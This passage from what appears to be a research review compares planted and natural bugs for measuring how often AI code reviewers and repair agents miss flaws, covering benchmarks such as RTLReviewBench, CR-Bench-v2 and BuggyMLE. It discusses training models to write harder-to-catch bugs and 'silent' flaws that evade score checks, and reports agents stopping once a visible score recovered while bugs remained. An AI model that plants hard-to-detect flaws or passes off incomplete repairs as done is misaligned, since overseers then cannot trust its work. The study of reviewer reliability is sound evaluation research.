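Wu and colleagues used an easier test for their machine-learning bugs, asking one expert whether each was plausible in code that companies actually use. The expert said yes to 27 out of 30. That result is hard to interpret because the sample included no real bugs, and the expert might have called nearly anything plausible. A model also rated the bugs for realism, and agents had the most trouble repairing the ones it rated highest. Many of these were poor design choices that made a system less accurate without making it obviously wrong.

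### Comparing solve rates with real bugs

Agents fixed far fewer of SWE-at-Scale's bugs than of the real bugs. The table also includes DeepSWE, a set of 113 new programming tasks written by human experts.

| Repairing model | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE | SWE-at-Scale | SWE-at-Scale+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.8% | 54.4% | 48.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.6% | 24.3% | 31.7% | 16.8% |
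| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 63.4% | 42.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 97.0% | 58.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% |

The gap of 38 to 53 points between the real bugs and SWE-at-Scale's probably overstates the difference in difficulty. SWE-bench Verified has been public since 2024, and OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of its problems during training. Agents may therefore remember how to repair some of the real bugs, an advantage they don't have with newly planted ones.

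DeepSWE largely avoids this problem because its solutions are new and never became part of the public projects. The first version of SWE-at-Scale was harder than DeepSWE for three agents, by 6 to 21 points, and easier for GPT-5.4-mini. However, DeepSWE's tasks are long engineering assignments, so a similar solve rate doesn't mean the bugs are similar.

The two versions of SWE-at-Scale are easier to compare with each other because they started from the same files and their patches both averaged about 19 lines. All four agents repaired a smaller share of the second version's bugs, by 7 to 15 points, so something other than patch length made those bugs harder. Part of the difference may come from which files ended up with usable bugs, because the second version produced one for 94% of the files and the first for only 73%.

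### Training a model to write harder bugs

The same experiments suggest that developers can train a model to write bugs that are harder to repair. Qwen3.5-9B, the 9-billion-parameter model behind SWE-at-Scale, also wrote bugs through deliberate edits without any special training. Agents' repair rate was 9 to 29 percentage points lower on the bugs it wrote after training than on these. The model was also given different instructions for the two sets, so training may not explain the whole difference.

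Training also made the bugs more varied. When the researchers asked the trained model for 200 bugs in each of 50 files, 88% of the usable ones were distinct, compared with 62% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had no special training in writing bugs.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one model to both insert and repair bugs. When they simply asked it for bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. More detailed instructions led to better practice bugs. They also rewarded the model for bugs that it could repair only occasionally. During training, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 10.4 points.

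But the reward for difficulty contributed little to that improvement. A model rewarded only for producing valid bugs repaired real ones almost as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single solve rate, estimated from a few attempts, is too noisy to teach a model what makes a bug hard. Their comparison measured how well the model learned to repair bugs, so it doesn't show whether the reward made the bugs it wrote harder. A low solve rate also doesn't guarantee that a bug is subtle because, as they point out, a bug writer could in theory reach any target rate by making tests fail at random.

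*SWE-Hub* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Baidu that aims to produce harder bugs without training the model that writes them. An agent changes one part of a project in a way that causes failures in another, and the accompanying bug report describes only the symptoms. The paper doesn't give solve rates, so it's unclear how much harder these bugs are.

### Hard to repair or hard to notice

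A low solve rate in SWE-smith, BugPilot or SWE-at-Scale shows that the bugs were hard to repair once noticed, not that they would have escaped review. In all three, every bug had to make an existing test fail, and the agent received a report of the symptoms.

A bug that is hard to notice may be easy to fix, and vice versa. The postage fault gives a wrong price on only one input in 8,000, so it could go unnoticed for years. But an agent told that a 1,000-gram express parcel costs 9 instead of 12 would find the faulty line almost immediately. A crash every time a program starts is obvious, but might take a week to fix.

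The wording of a bug report can also affect an agent's solve rate more than the bug itself does. In one example, Kim and colleagues changed only the problem description and kept the code, reference solution and tests the same. Their agent's solve rate was 0% when the description left out part of the required behaviour, 50% when it specified the behaviour precisely, and 100% when it named the faulty component, an input that triggered the error and the error message. This was a single task with a small model, but the differences are far larger than the 13 or 14 points that separated deliberate from accidental bugs in BugPilot.

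Wu and colleagues gave agents no description of the bugs, so their results come closer to measuring what agents overlook. When each project had ten bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 restored the machine-learning system's performance to 92% of its original level on average. But it fully repaired only 14% of the projects, often because it left some bugs in place. An agent that sees performance return to normal has less reason to keep searching. The agent's task was still to find and repair bugs, whereas a reviewer of ordinary work doesn't know whether there are any.

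Keeping only bugs that make a test fail also removes many of the bugs most useful for studying concealment. When Yang and colleagues asked a model to introduce bugs, 44% of its changes made no test fail. They discarded these without separating the harmless ones from real flaws that the tests had missed.

Zeng and colleagues use the term "Verification Coverage Paradox" for the problem that the most severe and subtle bugs may be the hardest to confirm with existing tests. They suggest that when a planted bug doesn't make any test fail, a model should try to write a new test that passes on the original program and fails on the altered one. Developers could then keep some of the real flaws they now discard.

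## Whether reviewers miss planted flaws as often as natural ones

Solve rates don't show what a reviewer would overlook. Ideally, a researcher would test whether reviewers miss planted flaws as often as natural ones by giving the same reviewers both kinds in the same pieces of work. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) did roughly this, with language models reviewing small circuit designs.

### Twelve reviewers and 114 circuit designs

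The designs are in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of the 114 designs has a written specification and two versions of a module (one block of a circuit). Both versions compile, but only one passes the design's tests in simulation. In 97 designs the flaw is natural, made by one of the Qwen2.5-Coder models in a failed attempt to write the circuit. Engineers planted the other 17 flaws by hand.

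A reviewer saw the specification with only one version of the module and couldn't run anything. It answered "correct" or "buggy", or abstained, and gave a short reason. In this matched design, every specification appears once with a correct module and once with a flawed one, so the miss rate and the false-alarm rate come from equally difficult specifications. Mahmud tested 11 models and counted one of them twice, with and without extended reasoning.

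The last two columns of the table cover a smaller experiment on 42 of the designs, for which Mahmud also had a mutant of the correct module.

| Reviewer | Flawed modules accepted (of 114) | Correct modules rejected (of 114) | Natural flaws missed (of 42) | Mutants missed (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extended reasoning | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
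| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 33 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 44 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 61 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 67 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 47 | 9 | 4 |
| All | 59 | 325 | 28 | 9 |

Across all 12 reviewers, the miss rate was 4.3% and the false-alarm rate was 24%. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, accounted for about half of the misses.

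A low miss rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is accurate, because a reviewer that rejected everything would miss nothing. GPT-4.1 came fairly close to that, missing only two flawed modules but rejecting 67 correct ones. It judged both the flawed and correct versions correctly for only 46 of the 114 designs. When Mahmud read the false alarms, he found that models repeatedly misapplied the rules of Verilog, invented requirements that weren't in the specification, or flagged legal but newer constructs.

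The order of the answer also affected the results. Mahmud's standard instructions were to give the verdict first and the reason afterwards. Asking GPT-4.1 to work through the circuit before giving a verdict cut its false alarms from 67 to 22 but raised its misses from 2 to 10. GPT-4.1 mini went from 61 false alarms to 21, and from 3 misses to 16. Mahmud treats the change as an improvement, and overall accuracy did rise, but for an evaluator who cares mainly about misses, both models became about five times worse. The stronger reviewers' results hardly changed.

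### Natural flaws and mutants in the same designs

On the 42 shared designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural flaws (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). All the natural flaws here came from models, and each mutant differed from the correct module by a single change, such as a swapped operator.

Mahmud checked this difference with a McNemar test, which is meant for paired judgments. Each reviewer faced a natural flaw and a mutant in the same design. Pairs in which the reviewer caught both or missed both don't show which flaw was harder, so the test uses only the pairs in which the reviewer missed exactly one. If both kinds were equally hard, the missed flaw would be the natural one in about half of those pairs.

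If no reviewer missed both flaws in the same design, there were 37 cases in which a reviewer missed exactly one of the two, and the missed flaw was the natural one in 28 of them. Flipping a fair coin 37 times would give a split at least that uneven about once in 400 tries. If some reviewers did miss both flaws in a design, the split is even more uneven. Mahmud reports a probability below one in 1,000.

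That calculation treats the 504 pairs as independent, but they are 42 designs, each reviewed by the same 12 models. If one natural flaw is unusually confusing, many models may miss it, and it then counts up to 12 times. Ten of the 12 models missed fewer mutants than natural flaws, GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and no natural flaws. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models reviewed the same flaws and for most of them the difference was only one or two designs.

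The rest of Mahmud's data suggests that a few hard flaws can greatly affect the miss rate. Reviewers other than Llama missed 4.1% of the natural flaws in the 42 shared designs and 1.1% of the mutants in them. In the remaining 72 designs, where nearly all the flaws were natural or hand-planted errors of the same general sort, they missed only 1.3%. The shared designs may therefore have happened to contain some difficult natural flaws.

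Random variation in the models' answers is a less likely explanation for the fall from 28 misses to nine. The reviewers judged the same 42 correct modules in both halves of the experiment and rejected them 111 times in one half and 104 times in the other, which is a proportionally much smaller difference.

The choice of mutants also affects the gap. Reviewers missed mutants from Mahmud's full set of 50 in 10 of 600 judgments. Six of those misses involved one type of change, swapping the two outcomes of a conditional expression. The miss rate was 5% for that type, about the same as for natural flaws, and 0.8% for the other five types combined. A set with more of these swaps might have shown little difference between mutants and natural flaws.

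Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to catch because they change one visible symbol, while a model's natural mistake sits in code the model wrote to look right. That is plausible, but the surrounding code also differs. The mutants sit in the reference module, and the natural flaws sit in modules a model wrote from scratch. A researcher could separate the effect of the flaw type from the effect of the surrounding code by putting mutants into correct modules that a model wrote.

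This is good evidence that simple mutants can make a reviewer look safer than it is, but it doesn't show that planted flaws in general are easier to catch. A fixed rule made these mutants by changing one symbol, and a capable model trying to write a convincing flaw can change more than that.

### Errors in the answer key

Mahmud started with 120 designs, on which reviewers appeared to miss twice as many flaws. They accepted 118 "buggy" modules, and 59 of those acceptances came from six designs.

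The logic of the modules in those six designs matched the reference, so they weren't really flawed. They failed the tests because of how the simulator handles time. One module just passed its input through to its output. It failed two of 100 checks because the simulator skipped an update at the start, and all 12 reviewers called it correct. Three other modules included an explicit delay, which made their outputs arrive slightly too late for the test.

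The usual precaution is to keep only flaws that make a test fail, but here it let harmless code through because the test oracle was wrong. The faulty oracle also made a fine-tuned version of the code-writing model seem to produce especially deceptive bugs, which most reviewers appeared to miss 30% to 50% of the time. All of those apparent misses came from the three modules with delays.

All 12 reviewers rejected one module that was labeled correct, and they were right to, because the reference contradicts one entry in the specification's table of required outputs. The tests didn't detect the contradiction. The 325 false alarms still include those 12 rejections.

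Similar checks are starting to appear for ordinary software. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) includes an audit of the labels in an existing collection of 737 pairs of correct and buggy programs.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A reviewer that calls a flawed module "buggy" gets credit even if it noticed something else or nothing. Mahmud therefore examined the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections. Two models compared each explanation with the real flaw, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked the explanations that the models labelled false.

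About 94% of the explanations identified the real flaw. Of the others, fifty described a defect that didn't exist (the human check confirmed 48 of these), and most of the rest were too vague to count. If only correctly explained rejections count as catches, the miss rate rises from 4.3% to about 10% overall, and from 26% to 59% for Llama.

In one design, the specification called for a circuit that changes only on a clock signal, but the flawed module could also reset at other times. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module because of a legal construct, and neither mentioned the reset. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly accepted the construct but overlooked the reset, so it approved the module. Only Gemini was scored as missing the flaw, although none of the three noticed it and Gemini had understood the language better.

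This audit covered the 114 designs but not the mutants. The comparison of 28 misses with nine therefore uses only the verdicts, and some catches in both groups may have been accidental.

The same problem affects reviews of pull requests, the sets of changes that developers propose for a project. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored security reviews of pull requests on whether the reviewer blocked the request and whether it named the vulnerability that made the request unsafe. They compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, with their own system, PRGuard, which proposes a possible vulnerability and then looks for evidence of it in the project's code.

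The comparison used 31 pull requests. Chen and colleagues call these "malicious", but they contain natural flaws. In 19 cases, developers had fixed a security problem incompletely. PRGuard had discovered the other 12 in real projects. These are the results for PRGuard running on a DeepSeek model:

| | Blocked, of 19 incomplete fixes | Flaw named, of 19 | Blocked, of 12 discoveries | Flaw named, of 12 |
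|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 14 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| PRGuard | 12 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

CodeRabbit blocked 24 of the 31 requests but named the right flaw in only 16. Its miss rate is therefore 23% if any block counts as a catch, and 48% if it also has to name the right flaw. In one case, a new feature let a user in one project resume saved work from another. CodeRabbit blocked that request for an unrelated problem with how a secret appeared on screen.

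The table is weaker evidence that PRGuard is the better reviewer. PRGuard's whole advantage comes from the 12 flaws it had originally found itself, using a different model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its score on those cases is biased. The two systems named the same number of the other 19 flaws.

Whether a wrong reason matters depends on what happens after the rejection. If a company discards every rejected change, the flaw is gone regardless of the reason given. If the author fixes the problem the reviewer named and resubmits the change, the real flaw is still there, and the reviewer now has less reason to object.

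Chen and colleagues also tested PRGuard on 44 planted flaws, which they made by altering real security fixes. In 37 of these, the pull request removed an existing protection, and PRGuard named the flaw every time with each of the two models they tried. In the other seven, the pull request was an incomplete fix that left out a protection, and PRGuard named three of the flaws. It named 12 to 14 of the 19 natural flaws, depending on the model. The planted flaws were easier to diagnose overall, but only because most of them appeared in the pull request as visible deletions. The seven omissions were, if anything, harder than the natural flaws, though seven cases are too few to be sure.

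### Why miss rates are much higher in real projects

Most current models miss fewer than 4% of flaws in small circuits. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on pull requests from established software projects, and the best of them missed about two thirds of the flaws.

Pereira and colleagues traced each real bug in SWE-bench Verified back to the pull request that had last changed the faulty lines, and kept the 174 cases that led to exactly one pull request. An agent then reviewed each of these pull requests as if it were new. The agent got credit only if a model judged that one of its comments identified the known bug.

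The two best agents, built on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, wrote a review and then revised it. They found 34% and 33% of the bugs, respectively. Both found nearly half of the high-severity bugs and about a quarter of the medium-severity ones. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8% of the bugs, although the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A team that checked only whether the comments were sensible would have been badly misled about how many bugs the product caught.

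The exact figures depend on which model judges the reviews. The same reviews by the GPT-5-mini agent scored 28% with one judge and 37% with another. People also found the judging difficult. When three experienced developers classified 60 comments, pairs of them agreed between 48% and 75% of the time.

The circuits and the pull requests differ in several ways that affect the miss rate:

- **The amount of code.** A circuit module has at most 134 lines. The repairs in CR-Bench-v2 change about nine lines on average, but the reviewer has to find the problem somewhere in a pull request that typically drew 36 comments from developers.
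- **The standard of correctness.** Mahmud's reviewers had a specification to check the module against. A pull request has a title and a description, and the reviewer must often infer what the code should do in unusual cases.
- **The question.** Mahmud asked whether one module was correct, and half of the modules weren't. Pereira and colleagues asked for any problems, and gave no credit towards the detection rate for finding a different real bug.
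- **The choice of flaws.** Every bug in CR-Bench-v2 had already made it into the project, so the original human reviewers had presumably missed it.

Stricter scoring explains only a small part of the difference, since Mahmud's reviewers still caught 90% of flaws when they had to give the right reason. Some of the bugs may have been impossible to spot at the time. Pereira and colleagues filtered out unsuitable cases with a model that judged each bug from its later report and repair. The model didn't check whether the original pull request contained enough information to reveal the bug. The agents they built couldn't run code or use other tools, so their results are not an upper limit for current models.

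*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) illustrates how open-ended ordinary review is. The researchers identified 447 improvements that people had suggested on 179 pull requests, then asked ChatGPT to review the same requests. ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions that people had made, but it also raised many other issues, about 40% of which were meaningful. A reviewer can therefore make useful comments without mentioning the flaw an evaluator is looking for.

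*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCR-Bench, a benchmark built from flaws that reviewers had noticed. It contains 2,269 reviews in which developers and reviewers went back and forth for at least two rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the most recorded defects, at 63%, and about 58% of the defects it reported were real. GPT-5.2 found 56%, and the weakest model found 34%.

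These figures reflect both how well a model detected defects and how well it kept track of what people had said, because it could read the earlier discussion, where a reviewer might already have pointed out the defect. About a quarter of the misses occurred because a model stopped mentioning a defect that nobody had fixed. The most common cause of false alarms was a model reporting a defect that had already been fixed.

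Most of the defects also don't make a program do the wrong thing. About 65% concern things like comments, layout, structure or missing tests, and only 13% are logic errors. On average, the models found half of the logic errors and 41% of the layout problems. Zheng and colleagues had people confirm each defect from the discussion and later changes, rather than by running the code. This is common in the field. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 104 papers, lists the limited use of tests that execute code among the field's main gaps.

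Zheng and colleagues also removed pull requests that were later found to introduce bugs. MCR-Bench therefore contains natural flaws that human reviewers caught, while CR-Bench-v2 consists entirely of natural flaws that they missed, so neither shows how often reviewers miss a typical natural flaw.

Comparing planted and natural flaws across such different tasks would be badly misleading. The miss rate was 67% for natural flaws in CR-Bench-v2 and 1.8% for mutants in small circuits, which makes natural flaws look 37 times as likely to be missed. Within the same 42 designs, natural flaws were only three times as likely to be missed as planted ones.

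### People as reviewers

Experiments with human reviewers offer no comparison as direct as Mahmud's. The best-known one with planted flaws is OpenAI's *LLM Critics* (2024), which used models that are now several generations old.

OpenAI asked its trainers, the contractors who produce and rate training data, to insert bugs by hand into code that ChatGPT had written. Each trainer then wrote feedback as if they had just discovered the bug. OpenAI used this material to train CriticGPT, a model that criticises code. Each trainer also compared several critiques of the code they had altered, and could easily tell which ones had caught the bug.

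*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) measured how often contractors caught bugs that someone else had inserted into code. CriticGPT, a model trained on inserted bugs, caught many more of them than the contractors did. That training can't fully explain the gap, because ordinary ChatGPT also caught more bugs than the contractors when asked to review the code.

The contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task, but they sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge it required. The researchers note that the group doesn't represent the best that people can do. An engineer reviewing changes to a familiar project might well have caught more.

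The study also included "naturally occurring" bugs, which ChatGPT had made on its own. These are harder to use for measuring misses because somebody has to find a natural bug before it can serve as a target, whereas a trainer who plants a bug already knows what the reviewer should find.

OpenAI has since said that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. OpenAI's later code reviewers can search a whole project and run code. Developers can also tell them to report only the most certain and serious problems or as many findings as possible. This trades missed bugs against false alarms, much as the order of the answer did for GPT-4.1.

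More recently, in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) planted faults in four Python files and tracked the eye movements of 32 software engineers as they reviewed the code. They didn't count how many of the faults the engineers found. Human developers had written all the original code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. The engineers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eyes moved over the code in much the same way. Khojah and colleagues take this to mean that the engineers reviewed the labelled passages no more thoroughly than the rest.

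Reviewers might still miss fewer flaws if they looked at the flawed code for longer. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at buggy code also found more bugs. But the participants in this experiment knew that nobody would assess their performance, so they may have searched less hard than they would at work.

Reading a model's review doesn't necessarily help people find the most important flaws. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of model-written reviews. They found more minor problems but didn't find additional serious ones, and they didn't save time or feel more confident. The model's comments had drawn their attention to the places it mentioned. If a model misses a planted flaw, a person who reads its comments first may therefore be less likely to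 look in the right place.

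## Planted flaws in security, machine-learning and hardware code

Most of the flaws described so far make a program give a wrong answer, which a test can compare with the right one. But a security vulnerability may never affect an honest user, a mistake in machine-learning code may only make a model slightly less accurate, and a fault in a chip design may stay hidden until the circuit reaches a rare state.

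### Flaws that only an attacker triggers

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to cause harm, such as reading files they shouldn't see. Offutt and Hayes wanted to weight each input by how often users supply it, which makes sense when failures are accidents. But an attacker chooses the input, so a vulnerability that ordinary users almost never trigger can still do its full damage.

Ordinary tests rarely reveal vulnerabilities, because they check that the program does what it should, and a vulnerable program usually does. Garg and colleagues note that most collections of vulnerabilities include no test that demonstrates the flaw. They used a Java collection that includes such tests, and kept the 45 vulnerabilities whose repaired versions passed every test.

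They then checked whether a tool with no special knowledge of security would reproduce these vulnerabilities by chance. They ran µBERT, the tool that replaces single symbols, on the repaired code. Of the 16,409 mutants it made, 646 (3.9%) failed exactly the same tests as the original vulnerability. Together, these mutants reproduced 25 of the 45 vulnerabilities (56%). About 17% of the mutants met the looser standard of sharing at least one failing test with the original, and they covered 40 of the 45 vulnerabilities.

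The matches are unevenly spread. One vulnerability, in a PDF library, accounts for 308 of the 646 mutants, and six others account for one each.

The paper lists 44 vulnerabilities individually, of which 34 fail only one test. Mutants matched 20 of those 34 and five of the other ten, including one that fails 15 tests, so sparse tests don't explain all the matches.

In these results, simple mutants seem to resemble vulnerabilities in test behaviour about as often as they resemble ordinary bugs. Gay and Salahirad found that 51% of the ordinary bugs they studied had a mutant that failed the same tests for the same reasons. However, µBERT started from repaired code, where a mutant could recreate a vulnerability just by disabling the check that developers had added, as in the endless-loop example. This would not be possible in code that never had the check.

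### Known vulnerabilities in whole projects

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested 11 detection tools on natural vulnerabilities only. They used 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types from C, C++ and Java projects. They also ran the tools on 24 current projects or parts of projects, where the number of vulnerabilities is unknown, and estimated how many of the warnings were false. The table shows two general coding agents and CodeQL, a widely used tool that searches code with fixed queries.

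| Tool | Known vulnerabilities found (of 265) | Warnings on current projects | Warnings judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 192 (72%) | 131 | 79% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 165 (62%) | 44 | 20% |
| CodeQL | 37 (14%) | 6,874 | 85% of a sample |

The agents therefore missed 28% and 38% of the known vulnerabilities. They could miss a larger share of new ones, because the known vulnerabilities come from public collections that the models may have seen in training.

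Codex's low rate of false warnings also calls for some caution, because Codex itself judged whether each warning, including its own, was real. It might repeat the mistake that led it to issue a false warning. People checked 621 of these judgements, covering warnings from all the tools, and agreed with 94%. That is reassuring overall, but Codex issued only 44 of the warnings, so a few wrong judgements would noticeably change its rate.

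The setup around a model affected detection more than the choice of model did. Codex, running on GPT-5.4, found 66 of the 110 vulnerabilities in C and C++. With the same model, the specialised detector RepoAudit found two and another, KNighter, found none.

Li and colleagues also examined why tools missed vulnerabilities. In C and C++, 80 of the two agents' 89 misses occurred because the agent overlooked a relevant function or didn't examine where the program called it. For example, a program leaks memory when it reserves some and never releases it. To find the leak, a reader has to know which functions reserve memory, and large projects often define their own. In one case, neither agent recognised such a function in a file of more than 17,000 lines.

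The researchers then gave the tools a list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory. With the list, Codex found 45 of the 50 leaks, up from 34. Claude Code found 48, up from 40, and CodeQL found 28, up from 3.

Vulnerabilities planted in short, self-contained programs would not pose this difficulty. A reviewer could catch nearly all of those and still miss a third of the vulnerabilities in a large project, even if planted and natural vulnerabilities were equally hard to spot in the same code.

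### Why a machine-learning flaw may fail no test

A machine-learning program trains a model on examples and then measures how well the model does on new ones. Nobody knows in advance exactly what the score should be, and even a correct program gives a slightly different score each time, because training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order. If a mistake makes training a little less effective, the program still runs normally and reports a believable score.

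Suppose a correct program averages 95% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between runs, and a flaw lowers the average to 94.5%. A tester flags any score below 94%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the tester will flag about 2% of runs of the correct program and 16% of runs of the flawed one, and so will miss the flaw about 84% of the time when checking a single run.

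Raising the threshold to 94.5% would catch the flaw half the time, but it would also reject the correct program in 16% of runs. Repeating the training works better. With 20 runs of each version, a standard statistical test would detect the difference about 88% of the time. If the flaw lowered accuracy by only half as much, the tester would need about four times as many runs for the same chance of detection, which adds up to a lot of computing time when each run takes hours.

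Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, ran into this problem when they tried to reproduce published deep learning faults. They ran the faulty and repaired versions of each program 20 times. For a fault that affected performance, they required a statistically significant difference of meaningful size, and the worst repaired run had to be at least as good as the best faulty run.

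They reproduced only 49 of the 90 faults they tried. Outdated software caused many of the failures, but in nine cases the repaired program was not significantly better than the faulty one, and in two it was worse.

With 20 runs of each version, their last condition usually holds only if the averages are almost four standard deviations apart, which is nearly two percentage points in the example above. The flaws that pass are dependable, but a collection built this way would exclude most flaws that lower a score only slightly.

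### Real faults that aren't quite real

Jahangirova and colleagues mainly studied whether the "real" faults that researchers use in this field are real. They found 305 of the 490 faults in five collections suitable for analysis. For each, they checked whether the faulty code, the repair and the training data matched the original report, and whether the data was realistic. Only 47 faults (15.4%) met all four conditions.

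One mismatch involves a fault described on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A program for recognising handwritten digits was right only 10% of the time, no better than guessing, because it rescaled the training labels instead of the test data. Correcting this raised accuracy to 95%. The repair in the published collection also changes two other parts of the network and the number of examples it processes at once. A researcher who compared planted faults with this fault would therefore be using a partly artificial example.

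The researchers also checked how many faults DeepCrime, a mutation tool for deep learning, could recreate. Its 24 mutation operators came from a study of real faults, but the operators could fully recreate only 62 of the 305 faults (20%). This figure understates what the tool can do, because one of the five collections uses a software library that DeepCrime doesn't support, and another consists of mismatches in data dimensions, which it wasn't designed to produce. Without them, the share is 43%.

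Neither percentage is comparable with the 73% of ordinary Java bugs that Just and colleagues found coupled to mutants, because Jahangirova and colleagues matched kinds of code change by hand and didn't run any mutants. A mutant that looks nothing like a real fault might still lower the score as that fault does, and one that makes the same kind of change might have a much smaller effect.

### Scores that recover while bugs remain

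Because real faults are scarce, Wu and colleagues planted their own. For BuggyMLE's main test, they built working projects for 22 past machine-learning competitions and had an agent introduce bugs. They kept a set of changes only if it made the program crash or lowered its score by more than three standard deviations of the variation between runs. Where they hadn't measured that variation, they required a drop of at least 10%.

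When a set of changes lowers the score, some of them can have no effect. The researchers therefore undid changes until the score recovered, then applied each one separately to the original program. Of the 364 changes in the initial collection, 97 (27%) had no material effect on the final test score. The researchers left almost all of these out of the final benchmark.

These are the shares of projects in which selected models repaired every bug:

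| Model | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | 23–60 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 32% | 14% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91% | 27% | 32% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 14% | 14% | 5% |

An agent had to repair every bug to succeed, so the steep decline doesn't show that the bugs became subtler. An agent with an independent 80% chance of repairing each bug would repair all of them 33% of the time with five bugs and 11% of the time with ten, close to the results for Claude Opus 5.5. Each reported percentage covers only 22 projects, so one project changes it by 4.5 points.

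The agents' instructions included the score that the working program should reach, which a reviewer of new work would not have. The agents therefore knew that something was wrong and roughly how much improvement to look for, but they could also be tempted to stop once they reached that score. In a separate experiment with 190 other projects and about ten changes in each, Claude Opus 5 restored the original score in 69% of its attempts but repaired the planted bugs in only 53%. Nearly a quarter of the restored programs still had bugs, and a reviewer judging by the score alone would have approved them.

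Some bugs don't affect the score the agents can see. The agents could measure performance on practice data, but the official score came from data they never saw. One planted bug left the practice score at 0.953 but cut the official score to 0.017. All ten models the researchers examined in detail repaired a smaller share of these "silent" bugs than of visible ones.

Even within the same projects, the agents had more trouble with bugs that a model had rated as realistic. In projects with about ten bugs that included both high and lower ratings, Claude Sonnet 5 completely removed 12 of the 93 highly rated bugs and 29 of the 104 lower-rated ones, so differences between projects can't easily explain the gap. An evaluation that relied on the less realistic bugs could therefore overstate how well a checker handles realistic ones.

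### Chip designs and their regression tests

Chip designers need to find flaws early because they can't easily change a circuit after manufacture. They simulate the design and run regression tests, which they repeat after each change. *BugGen* (Jasper, Luu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old by late 2026, to plant bugs in five parts of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip.

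BugGen produced 500 bugs, each made up of two changes, and every bug made at least one regression test fail. The system counted both changes as successful if any test failed, so one of the two changes in a bug may have been harmless.

On the first attempt, 538 of 1,000 changes caused a test to fail, 358 prevented the design from compiling, and 104 compiled without causing any test to fail. Jasper and colleagues describe these 104 as undetected bugs and as evidence of gaps in the tests.

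The paper describes no check for equivalent mutants, so some of the undetected changes may be harmless. The tests missed 72 of the 153 changes that compiled in the part that controls encryption, but caught every one in two other parts. The encryption tests may be weak, or that circuit may contain logic that can change without affecting its output. An engineer would have to examine the 72 changes to find out.

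BugGen also planted more undetected changes than Certitude, a commercial tool that applies fixed rules. In a 279-line design, each tool produced 169 changes that compiled. The tests missed 36 of BugGen's and two of Certitude's. Language models had a similar advantage over rule-based tools in the Python experiments, but Kiele and colleagues had a second set of tests to confirm that their models' mutants were real flaws. BugGen's changes had no such check, so part of its lead could come from harmless changes.

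The model took about 16 seconds to write each bug, including retries, while checking a bug in simulation took more than six minutes on average.

Jasper and colleagues also argue that the planted bugs are realistic because a separate system they trained on these bugs classified test failures correctly 88% to 93% of the time. This shows that the bugs leave recognisable patterns. The paper doesn't report whether the system could also classify failures from natural bugs, which would be better evidence of realism.

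### What changes from field to field

Hardware has the clearest test oracle of the three fields. Engineers usually have a specification, and a simulator gives the same output every time they run a test with the same inputs and settings. This kind of oracle can still be wrong, as it was for the six harmless circuits that Mahmud had to remove from RTLReviewBench.

In security, evaluators often have a reliable way to check only for flaws that someone already knows about. They can therefore measure the miss rate for vulnerabilities planted in a current project, but not for those that occur there naturally.

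Machine-learning programs are judged by a score, with no exact right answer to check it against. An evaluator who plants a flaw can confirm its effect by comparing many training runs of the original and altered programs, for example 40. A reviewer normally has only the altered program and may see only a single score. They can't tell whether 94.5% is a disappointing result or the best the method can do, so they may miss the flaw.

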